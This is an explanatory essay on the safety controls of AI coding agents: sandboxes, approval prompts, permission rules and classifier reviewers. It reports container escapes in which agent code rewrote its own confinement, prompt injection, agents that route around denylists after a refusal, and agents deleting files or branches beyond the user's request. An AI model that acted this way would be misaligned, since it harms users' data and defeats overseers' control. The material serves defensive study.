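The model executes nothing and never needs the user's email password. The developer's program decides whether to act on each request, and it can reject an unknown function, an unexpected recipient or a tenth email in a row. The developer writes the program and the model supplies only a function name and its arguments, whereas with `exec` the model wrote the whole program. Willison (2023), in *13th June 2023*, likened the feature to ReAct, an earlier pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and requesting actions. OpenAI made the pattern more reliable, since developers no longer had to pick a command out of loosely formatted text.

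The protection depends on how tightly the function restricts its arguments. Another of OpenAI's examples was a function called `sql_query`, which accepts any database query as text. If the program runs the query unchecked, the model can do whatever the program's database account allows, perhaps including deleting customer records. A function that accepts any Python program would have the same problem as LLMMathChain. The JSON description can require the argument to be text, but it can't ensure that the text is harmless. Coding agents usually need a function this broad, because much of their job is running arbitrary commands.

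OpenAI also acknowledged that function calling left prompt injection unsolved. Its announcement cited a demonstration in which untrusted data in a tool's output got the model to take unintended actions. The company advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user to confirm before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

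The confirmation step is the stronger part of this advice because it lets a person catch the effect of planted text, such as an email to a stranger, before it happens. However, people who see many prompts start approving them without reading. The advice about trusted tools is harder to follow, because even a trustworthy tool can return text from untrusted sources. For example, an email program written by the developer will still fetch messages from anyone who knows the user's address.

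### Auto-GPT asked before every step

Auto-GPT had used confirmation since the spring. According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released the open-source program on 30 March 2023. It was designed to pursue a goal through many steps without a new prompt for each one. Users typically ran it on their own computers, so the developer's program and the user's files could be on the same machine.

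The user typed a goal, such as comparing the prices of several products. The model divided it into smaller tasks and proposed a command, perhaps to open a website, write a file or run Python. Auto-GPT printed the model's reasoning and the command, then waited for the user's approval. Once the user approved, it ran the command, gave the result to the model and asked for the next command. Users could also approve several steps at once, as the tutorial site ByteXD explained.

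Auto-GPT's continuous mode removed the approvals. *Usage*, an early guide to the program, marked the mode with a skull, called it "NOT recommended", and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could stop the agent with a key press, and later versions let them cap the number of steps. Neither measure would have helped much against a single destructive command, which can finish before the user has read it.

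The guide also described a self-feedback mode, in which the agent checked whether its own actions matched its goals. This could catch some ordinary mistakes, but it was a poor substitute for approval because a web page that misled the model into proposing a command could also mislead it when it checked that command.

### An agent that could edit its own confinement

Auto-GPT also used Docker containers to limit what its Python code could reach. Three advisories from July 2023 describe ways to bypass its controls. The project fixed all of these flaws in version 0.4.3.

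The most severe flaw affected people who ran Auto-GPT itself in Docker with one particular setup. A settings file specified how to build the container and which of the computer's folders it could reach, and code inside the container could change that file. According to *CVE-2023-37273* (2023) in OSV, a public vulnerability database, malicious Python could rewrite the file and gain control of the host computer the next time the user started Auto-GPT. OSV lists a severity of 8.1.

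A second flaw affected people who ran Auto-GPT directly on their computers. Auto-GPT ran only the generated Python in a temporary container, which was supposed to have access to a single workspace folder. But the model also chose the code's filename, which Auto-GPT didn't check properly. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) explains that a malicious name could place the file outside the workspace and overwrite part of Auto-GPT. The next time Auto-GPT started, the altered program would run outside the container.

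In both cases the container could work correctly for the whole session and still fail to protect the user, because the agent could write to files that defined its own confinement. The changes took effect when the program restarted. A program outside the sandbox must therefore keep its settings and source code where code inside the sandbox can't modify them. Later coding agents repeated the mistake of leaving their settings files open to such changes.

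The remaining advisory concerned the approval screen. Auto-GPT used coloured text to separate its own messages from the model's, and users relied on those messages when deciding which commands to allow. According to the project's advisory on GitHub, a malicious website could get the model to repeat hidden formatting codes, which then printed misleading messages on the screen. OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023) rates this flaw at only 3.1. That seems fair for a flaw that runs no code by itself, but the score understates how useful the flaw is to an attacker who needs the user's approval, because a user can only refuse a harmful command if the screen shows what it is.

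Auto-GPT did well in tests by Liu and colleagues, but they examined version 0.4.7, which was released after these flaws were fixed. They cited the settings-file flaw as evidence that containers weren't foolproof. They also thought that starting a separate container for each piece of code made Auto-GPT considerably less efficient.

### AutoGen made containers the default

Despite that drawback, Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building applications in which several agents exchange messages, began running code in containers by default in January 2024. Typically one AutoGen agent wrote code and another ran it. Before version 0.2.8, the code ran wherever AutoGen was running unless the developer chose otherwise. On a laptop, that code could reach the user's files.

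From version 0.2.8, AutoGen started a Docker container, ran the code in it and shut it down. If AutoGen was already inside a container, it ran the code there without creating another. If Docker wasn't running, AutoGen stopped with an error. Running the code directly on the user's machine instead would have left careless users as unprotected as they were before.

AutoGen's developers made the change because new users in particular could easily overlook the risk of running code locally, and they wanted users to make that decision knowingly. Users could still opt out by turning off code execution, setting `use_docker` to `False` for a single agent, or using an environment variable (a setting kept outside the code) to turn Docker off for all agents.

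AutoGen's default of running code in a Docker container was better than requiring Docker or relying on a warning. Developers with a good reason to run code locally could do so with one line, and people who had never considered the question got the container. But the container mainly protected the host computer. Docker containers can normally connect to the internet, and AutoGen's announcement mentioned no new limit on network access, so malicious code could still send out any data the developer had given it.

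### How much a container buys

A flaw in runc became public on 31 January 2024 as CVE-2024-21626. Through a leftover reference, a container could reach the host's files. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, called the result a "full container breakout". The flaw had a severity score of 8.6, and runc 1.1.12 fixed it.

OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) describes two ways an attacker could gain full control of the host. The attacker could persuade someone to start a container from a malicious image, the package of files from which Docker builds a container. Or an attacker who already controlled code in a running container could wait for someone outside to start another command there, in a folder the attacker could predict. The advisory gives the malicious-image attacks higher scores, but describes escapes from a running container as arguably more dangerous in practice because nobody has to choose a bad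 image.

The risk to an AI application therefore depended on how it used containers. AutoGen started a new container from its default image or a user-supplied one, ran the code and shut the container down, which left little opportunity for the second attack. An agent that keeps a container open and repeatedly sends commands into it seems more exposed, especially if it always works in the same project folder.

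Sarai recommended security features such as SELinux, which restricts what Linux programs may do, because they reduced the damage from a breakout. But they didn't prevent one, and he strongly advised users to install the update. It made runc check that a new program's working folder was inside the container, and close any leftover references before starting the program. The maintainers also examined three similar programs and found none exploitable in the same way, though they attributed one of those results to "pure luck".

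A breakout of this kind is still far harder than the attacks on apps that used `exec`. In seven of the apps that Liu and colleagues broke into, an ordinary request was enough to run commands on the server. With a properly configured container, the same request would give the attacker control of only the container, and reaching the host would take a second, unpatched flaw.

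## Open Interpreter and code run on the user's own computer

Open Interpreter, an open-source command-line program, ran a model's code on the user's computer without a container. Terminal Trove's *Nanocoder vs. Open Interpreter* dates the program's first release to 14 July 2023, eight days after OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Open Interpreter's developers presented it as a local version of OpenAI's tool.

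### Why users wanted local execution

Open Interpreter's developers called OpenAI's service "heavily restricted" in the notes to version 0.1.0, from about September 2023. They listed its lack of internet access, limited set of packages, 100 MB upload cap and 120-second limit on each run.

In one of the project's examples, a user asks for subtitles on every video in a folder, looks at the result, and asks for larger subtitles. With the hosted tool, the user would have to upload the videos and download the results, and one long video could exceed both the size and time limits. Open Interpreter could work directly in the folder, install whatever software the job needed, run for hours, and leave the finished videos there for the next request.

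Most of the restrictions also limited the damage a bad program could do, because a program that can edit every video in a folder can also ruin them all.

### From request to execution

Open Interpreter used function calling to give the model about the broadest function possible. The function, `exec`, took the name of a programming language and code to run in it, so the model could write any program in Python, JavaScript or the command shell.

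Willison (2024), in *open-interpreter*, described trying the program that November. One request went as follows.

1. He typed "find largest files on my desktop".
2. GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's servers, returned a short Python program.
3. Open Interpreter displayed the code in his terminal and asked whether to run it, yes or no.
4. He agreed, and his computer ran it.
5. Open Interpreter sent the output back to GPT-4o, which listed five files, the largest a 4.06 GB screen recording.

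The code ran as an ordinary process with the user's full rights. The developers warned in the notes to version 0.1.0 that this could lead to "unexpected outcomes like data loss or security risks".

Users could also turn off the question in step 3 by starting the program with `-y` or setting `auto_run` to true. The developers told these users to be careful with requests that changed files, to watch the program "like a self-driving car", and to be ready to close the terminal. They also suggested running it on a hosted service such as Google Colab or Replit. That was safer, but the program lost direct access to the user's own files, which was a main reason for installing it.

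Some command-line programs ask for confirmation before they install or remove something. Open Interpreter's example of customising the model's standing instructions told the model to run shell commands with `-y`, so that the user wouldn't have to confirm them. A user who copied the example and also turned on `auto_run` could lose both the program's confirmation prompt and Open Interpreter's own request for approval before running code.

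| | ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, 2023 | Open Interpreter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose machine runs the code | OpenAI's | The user's |
| With what privileges | Use of a temporary workspace | Everything the user's account can do |
| With what network access | None, by design | Whatever the computer can reach |
| Who approves a command | Nobody | The user, or nobody with `auto_run` |
| Whose text can reach the model | The user's, plus uploaded files and pages opened by other tools | The user's, plus any file or page whose contents the code prints |

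### One person's reading of the code

OpenAI's sandbox limited what a bad program could do even if nobody noticed the problem. Open Interpreter instead relied on the user to read the code before approving it. If the user missed a problem and pressed "y", nothing else in the default setup protected their files.

Open Interpreter's safety documentation called running a model's code "inherently risky" and told users to understand the code before running it. But the notes to version 0.1.0 also quoted OpenAI's hope that such tools would "open the benefits of programming to new audiences". Many people in those audiences can't read code, so they can't judge whether to approve it when prompted.

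Suppose a user asks for help deleting duplicate photos, and the model proposes this program:

```python
from pathlib import Path

seen = set()
for photo in Path("Photos").rglob("*.jpg"):
    if photo.name in seen:
        photo.unlink()
    seen.add(photo.name)
```

A user who doesn't know Python may not realise that `unlink` deletes a file, and even one who does may not see that comparing only the file names is a mistake. Cameras reuse names such as IMG_0001.jpg, so folders from two holidays can contain different photos with the same name, and the program would permanently delete one of them.

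Even a careful expert sees only part of what will run. If the model's code installs and calls a package, most of the code that runs comes from the package, and the approval prompt doesn't show that code.

The project's documentation described the model as a primary safety mechanism, because GPT-4 would refuse to run a command that erased the whole disk. This was a reasonable defence against the most obvious accidents. It would do little to stop the photo program, which looks like a genuine attempt at the task. A model misled by planted text may also not recognise that it is doing harm.

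### Scanning the code

The developers added an experimental safe mode, off by default, to help users judge the model's code. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* explains that the mode disabled automatic running and scanned the code with semgrep, a tool that searches programs for patterns associated with security flaws. Users could have it scan everything or ask them each time. The developers did not guarantee that this made the code safe.

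They also suggested checking packages with guarddog, a scanner for malicious Python and JavaScript packages. The user would add an instruction, in capital letters, telling the model to scan every package before installing it. This was much weaker than a check built into Open Interpreter, because it worked only if the model followed the instruction. An attacker could plant text in a web page telling the model to skip the scan.

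Willison was skeptical of scanning and thought running the code in a sandbox would be "much more robust", though he added that sandboxing Python was still very difficult. He was right to prefer the sandbox, because it only has to block a forbidden action when the program attempts it, whereas a scanner has to predict what the program will do.

Like PandasAI's list of blocked keywords, a scanner's rules can miss code that does the same thing in a different way. A rule might look for a call that deletes files, but the program could instead overwrite them with nothing, run another program to delete them, or assemble the delete function's name while running. It could also download the harmful code after the scan, so that code isn't in the text the scanner checks.

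More rules would help, but they can't make a scanner right about every script. A script could run a long calculation and then delete the user's files. To decide whether that script is safe, a scanner would have to work out whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every possible calculation. A scanner could reject anything it can't prove safe, but then it would reject a great deal of ordinary code.

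Semgrep has practical limits too. The security company Trail of Bits, in its instructions for using Semgrep, requires rules written by outside groups because they catch flaws that the official collection misses. Trail of Bits also reports that the paid version, which can follow data from one file to another, finds about 250% more real problems. That ability matters less for the short scripts that Open Interpreter usually ran, but missing rules can leave flaws undetected in any script.

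The photo program is different because it contains no security flaw. The user asked for photos to be deleted, but the program deletes the wrong ones. A scanner can't detect that mistake without information about the request and how the user's camera names files. Scanning was still useful as an easy way to flag known dangerous patterns, provided that users kept reading the code even after a clean result.

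### The experimental sandboxes

Open Interpreter added experimental Docker support in early 2024. According to Open Interpreter's *Releases*, the same update let the model control the calendar, contacts, email and text messages on a Mac. An earlier update had let it take screenshots, click the mouse and read the clipboard. The default setup was therefore gaining more ways to act on the user's behalf, while users still had to set up isolation themselves.

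Setting up a container took some work. Open Interpreter's guide, *Docker*, told users to install Docker, write a short file describing the container, build it and start Open Interpreter inside. The container couldn't see the user's files unless the user shared a folder with it. Someone who wanted help with photos would have to share the photo folder, and the program above would then delete the same photos, but the container would protect everything outside that folder.

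Open Interpreter's guide to isolation claimed that a container "completely isolates" the program from the user's system. That was too strong, because the container shares the system's kernel and any folders the user has shared with it. The instructions also put the user's OpenAI key inside the container and set no limit on internet access, so malicious code from the model could have read the key and sent it elsewhere without escaping the container.

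Another option sent only Python code to E2B's cloud sandbox. Shell commands and JavaScript still ran on the user's computer. The model set the language in each `exec` call, and this determined whether the code ran in the sandbox. If the model switched from Python to a shell command, perhaps because the command was shorter, the work moved back to the user's machine, even if E2B's isolation had no flaws. The documentation disclosed this, but a user who had set up a sandbox could easily assume that it covered everything.

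These options were sensible, and the project called isolation "by far the safest way" to run Open Interpreter. But none of them was on by default, whereas AutoGen had used containers by default since January 2024.

### What stayed on the machine

Running code locally had a privacy advantage. To analyse a file with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, the user had to upload the whole file to OpenAI. Open Interpreter could run code that read the file on the user's disk, then send only the output to the model. Each of the five files on Willison's desktop was larger than the hosted tool's 100 MB limit in 2023, but GPT-4o could rank them without receiving any of the video.

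GPT-4o did receive the files' names, one of which included a person's name and the word "podcast". File names alone can reveal a medical condition or a job application. Open Interpreter's *All Settings* explains that the program passed the code's output to the language model. Whatever the code printed therefore left the computer when the model was remote. The amount depended on the task. Adding up a column of salaries might send a single total, but summarising a letter usually meant sending the letter. When the model controlled the screen, a screenshot could include anything that was open.

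A user could avoid this by running the model locally as well. Version 0.1.0 supported Code Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model for programming, through the `--local` option. The request, the code and its output could then stay on the machine. To keep all data there, the user also had to switch off usage reporting and some online features. Running the model locally did not restrict the code, which could still send files over the internet.

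The local option also weakened one of the project's safety measures. Open Interpreter's *Best Practices* recommended GPT-4 as "probably your safest bet", because it would outperform local models and generally refuse to run unsafe code. The safety documentation said local models such as Mistral had "little or no alignment", meaning little training to refuse harmful requests. Users therefore had to choose between keeping their data on their own computer and using a model that was less likely to damage it. A sandbox with no network access would have made that choice easier, since it would limit the damage from a local model's mistakes without relying on the model to refuse.

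### Rebuilt on Codex

The current Open Interpreter is a different program, written in Rust. GitPedia's *Openinterpreter*, which reproduces the project's own description as of June 2026, calls it a fork of OpenAI's Codex, meaning its developers started from a copy of that coding agent's source code. They aim it at low-cost models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. It runs commands in a sandbox built from the operating system's own features on macOS, Linux and Windows. Volunteers maintain the original Python version as a separate project.

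The new version has two separate controls, a sandbox and an approval policy, according to Pozo Ramos's *Open Interpreter* on the tutorial site Real Python. The sandbox can make files read-only, allow changes in the working folder, or be switched off. The approval policy can be "untrusted", "on-request" or "never". OpenAI says that in Codex, "untrusted" means asking before running any command outside a trusted set, while "on-request" means asking only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox.

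This improves on the 2023 design because approval is no longer the only protection. If a user approves a bad command that runs inside the sandbox, the operating system still limits what the command can change. Users also see fewer prompts, so they may read each one more carefully.

In 2023, Open Interpreter would have displayed the photo program's code and waited for approval. If the user now starts Open Interpreter in the photo folder, allows changes there and chooses "on-request", the program can delete the photos without a prompt, because deleting them doesn't require leaving the sandbox. An expert therefore loses a chance to catch the mistake, though someone who can't read Python loses little.

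A user can still remove both protections with a single option, `--yolo`, which Pozo Ramos considers suitable only for throwaway environments. Promptfoo's *Open Interpreter*, a guide to testing the agent, warns that the built-in sandbox is "not a security boundary for hostile models". It recommends a disposable workspace or a second sandbox outside the program for riskier settings, such as live network access or permission to change files.

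## Coding agents and permission rules

Asking the user before running each program, as Open Interpreter did, works well enough when a request takes two or three programs. The coding agents that developers adopted in 2024 and 2025 ran far more commands. Cursor is a code editor built around language models, and Cline is an add-on for the editor VS Code. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, released in February, April and June 2025, work in the terminal. Any of these agents might search a project, edit ten files, install a package and run the tests eight times to finish one task, all on the developer's machine.

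Suppose a task takes 60 commands and the developer spends ten seconds reading each. That is only ten minutes of reading, but the permission prompts arrive at unpredictable moments, and the agent does nothing until someone answers. The developer has to stay at the screen for the whole job, which removes much of the reason for handing it over. The longest jobs were also getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

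Developers of these agents responded with permission rules, which settle in advance which actions need the user's approval. A lecture at UT Austin says every such system must determine what the agent can touch and when it must ask. A sandbox sets the limits on what it can touch, and permission rules mostly determine when it must ask. Agents vary a great deal in which of these controls they have. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents. Mini-SWE-agent limits only cost and the number of steps, whereas Codex combines written rules, a second model that reviews requests, and an operating-system sandbox.

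### From request to prompt in Claude Code

In 2025, Claude Code let the model read and search files freely, but by default "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (Bash is a common command shell), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Thariq Shihipar, who now works at Anthropic, first tried Claude Code around the release of the Opus 4 model. In a conversation Willison published, he recalled that Opus 4 was a great model, "but you were reading permission prompts".

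When Claude Code requests permission for an action, the developer can refuse, allow it once, or allow it and choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, the last choice lasts until the end of the session for file edits. For shell commands it is permanent, but it covers only that command in that project's folder.

Developers can also write rules themselves, in a settings file. A small set might look like this:

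```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(git *)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code checks every request against the rules in a fixed order, and the first match decides.

1. It starts with the deny rules. If the model tries to open `.env`, a file where many projects keep passwords, Claude Code refuses without asking anyone.
2. It then checks the ask rules. The command `git push origin main` sends the developer's changes to a shared copy of the project, so Claude Code shows a prompt.
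3. Next come the allow rules. `git status`, which lists changed files, matches `git *` and runs immediately.
4. If no rule matches, Claude Code falls back on its default for that kind of action. It reads a file without asking but prompts before an edit or a shell command.

`git push origin main` also matches the allow rule, but Claude Code stops at an earlier matching rule before checking that one. This order lets a developer grant a broad permission and make exceptions to it.

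A developer can turn off all permission prompts by starting the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The agent can then use all the rights of the developer's account without approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined permission systems in 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a remembered approval to delete the contents of a `build` folder becomes dangerous if somebody later puts the only copy of a report there.

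### Auto-run in Cursor and approval policies in Codex

Cursor's main control in 2025 was the auto-run setting, which let the agent run terminal commands without waiting for a click. Codex, like the rebuilt Open Interpreter, pairs an approval policy with a sandbox. The Codex rows below follow OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and all but the last apply when the sandbox allows changes in the working folder.

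| Setting | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, auto-run off | No terminal commands | The user decides |
| Cursor, auto-run on | Terminal commands, apart from any that the user's lists hold back | The user decides |
| Codex, `untrusted` | File edits in the working folder, and commands known only to read | The user decides |
| Codex, `on-request` | Edits and commands that stay in the working folder and off the network | The user decides |
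| Codex, `granular` | The same | The user decides on chosen kinds of request, and Codex rejects the others |
| Codex, `never` | Whatever the sandbox permits | The sandbox blocks it |
| Codex, `--yolo` | Everything, with no sandbox | Nothing is left to decide |

Codex's `never` setting leaves the sandbox in place, although it sounds like Claude Code's option for skipping permissions. As a starting point, Codex recommends `on-request` for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. Version control records past versions of files, which makes a bad edit much easier to reverse.

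### What a command's text leaves out

A rule such as `Bash(git *)` matches a pattern against the text of a command, but that text does not reliably indicate what the command will do.

Permission rules are harder to apply when a single line holds several commands. `git status && npm test` lists the changed files and then, if that worked, runs the project's tests. A checker that read only the start of the line would approve all of it because `git status` is harmless. Claude Code recognises `&&` and similar operators, checks each command separately, and saves a rule for each one that needed approval. This handles ordinary cases, but the shell is a programming language with many ways to combine commands, and a checker that interprets a line differently from the shell will sometimes approve a command it shouldn't.

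The other difficulty is that a permitted program can start another one. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists as its test, and a coding agent can edit that file. If a developer has chosen "don't ask again" for `npm test`, that approval still applies after the command changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the same point about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine in a prompt, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

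Rules that allow a whole programming language are broader still. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` allows nearly everything, as LLMMathChain's use of `exec` did. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with `--yolo`.

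Permission rules can fail because an allowlist entry covers more than its author realised or because a denylist leaves something out. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 denylists published on GitHub. They found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the class tested, meaning that another command could do what the list was meant to block. Lists that aim to block specific operations were missing an average of 217 commands each, so completing them would be laborious.

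*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. This is usually helpful, but it means a well-meaning agent can get around a denylist by doing the forbidden thing with a different command, even when no attacker is involved. A denylist is still worth having against obvious accidents, but it's a weak choice as the main protection.

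### How people answer prompts

If rules can't settle every case, the remaining prompts work only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither figure comes with a sample size.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because an agent that mostly proposes sensible commands should get mostly approvals. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference may well mean that people read plans more closely. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one only because they prefer another design.

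Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people choosing in advance not to be asked for permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

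People use full auto-approval more often as they gain experience with Claude Code. Anthropic's February study covered interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

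That interpretation is plausible for some users, but an interruption is a weaker check than it may seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Like Auto-GPT's stop key, an interruption also can't undo a finished command. The study is limited because it covers one company's product over a few months and relied on Claude to classify the reasons. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed than average from the start.

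There is less independent evidence, but it is consistent with this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people about prompts for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when rushed. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants fewer checks.

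*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action (some reports fell into both groups). People mostly report things that went wrong, so these counts can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, but they do show that the wording of prompts is part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in released products show one raw command line, and a developer in a hurry can't easily tell from that which files will change.

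### An illustration: 100 prompts, one harmful command

Suppose an agent shows a user 100 prompts in a day, one of them for a harmful command. The user reads 20 carefully and approves the rest at a glance. If the harmful command is equally likely to be in any position, the chance that it gets a careful reading is

20 ÷ 100 = 0.2, or 20%.

If a user carefully reads a random 20 of 100 commands, a single harmful command has an 80% chance of going through unread. If there are two harmful commands, the chance that the user reads both carefully is 20/100 × 19/99, or about 4%. If the user recognises the danger in only half of the harmful commands they read, the chance of stopping a single one falls from 20% to 10%.

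These numbers are invented, but an experiment that Anthropic commissioned produced similar ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

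The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if real users caught several times as many dangerous commands as the testers' 13.6%, they could still miss many. The fall during the session is harder to explain by the low stakes, which stayed the same throughout.

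Cutting the number of prompts should help, but only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, which would leave 16 of the 100 in the illustration. This user could read all 16, but would gain only if the harmful command were among them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely.

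The simulation also included an attack that exhausts the approver with requests. Against one type of simulated approver, it always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and about half the time when it was limited. Simulated people aren't good evidence about real ones, but the result illustrates that whoever controls an agent can also control how often it asks for approval.

*Options, Not Clicks* tested a way to make the easiest answer safer by limiting "Always Allow" to a narrow scope, such as one folder, instead of everything a tool could do. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times more often than with ordinary prompts, but each grant allowed less. The result is promising but preliminary, since the study had only 16 participants.

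### A second model as the approver

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting a model decide some approvals. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, each action that the Claude Code agent proposes goes through up to three stages.

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and anything covered by the user's own narrow allow rules. It sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
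2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the developer can review afterwards through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model considers the same material again with written reasoning, and this second step allows most of the harmless actions that the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool output for planted instructions and adds a warning before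 the agent receives it.

Anthropic describes a case from its own staff in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some. Auto mode would block this command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion was hard to reverse. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

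OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. A second agent reviews only the first agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. After those refusals, the first agent finds a safer route in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, the user would have been interrupted 720 times.

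This makes the two systems behave differently in the case from *Overeager Coding Agents*, where an agent tidying a folder deleted a file with the only copy of some passwords. If the agent used a shell command to delete the file, Claude Code would send the command to its classifier. Codex would not send it to its reviewer, because the file is inside the working folder.

Both companies published error rates. For Codex, the table converts the approval and detection rates into errors.

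| System and test | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Claude Code, invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Codex, requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Not given | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex, invented actions beyond the user's request | Not given | Allowed 9.7% |
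| Codex, invented prompt injections | Not given | Allowed 0.7% |

Each company built its own tests, so the figures don't allow a fair comparison between the products. The 17% is the most informative because it comes from actions an agent really tried to take, but it represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. For the last figure, OpenAI counted only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and tampering, the reviewer allowed 9.8%, though they considered most of those misses too minor to matter.

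In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history, though the request can look like agreement. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem will probably last, because people often don't say, or haven't decided, exactly what they are permitting.

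### Whether the exchange is worth making

The best argument for having a model review commands is that human approval, the alternative most people use, stops far fewer dangerous ones. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. Keeping the testers as a second check would have caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

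Anthropic's other evidence is less convincing. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research devised attacks on auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, which makes the improvement more believable.

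Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attempt prompt injection attacks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of Claude's resistance in this test didn't come from auto mode, since the average success rate against Anthropic's newest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off. Auto-review made a larger difference to Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

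Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He was right to want this, because nearly all the favourable numbers come from the companies selling the products, and a test with a fixed set of attacks doesn't cover attacks invented later.

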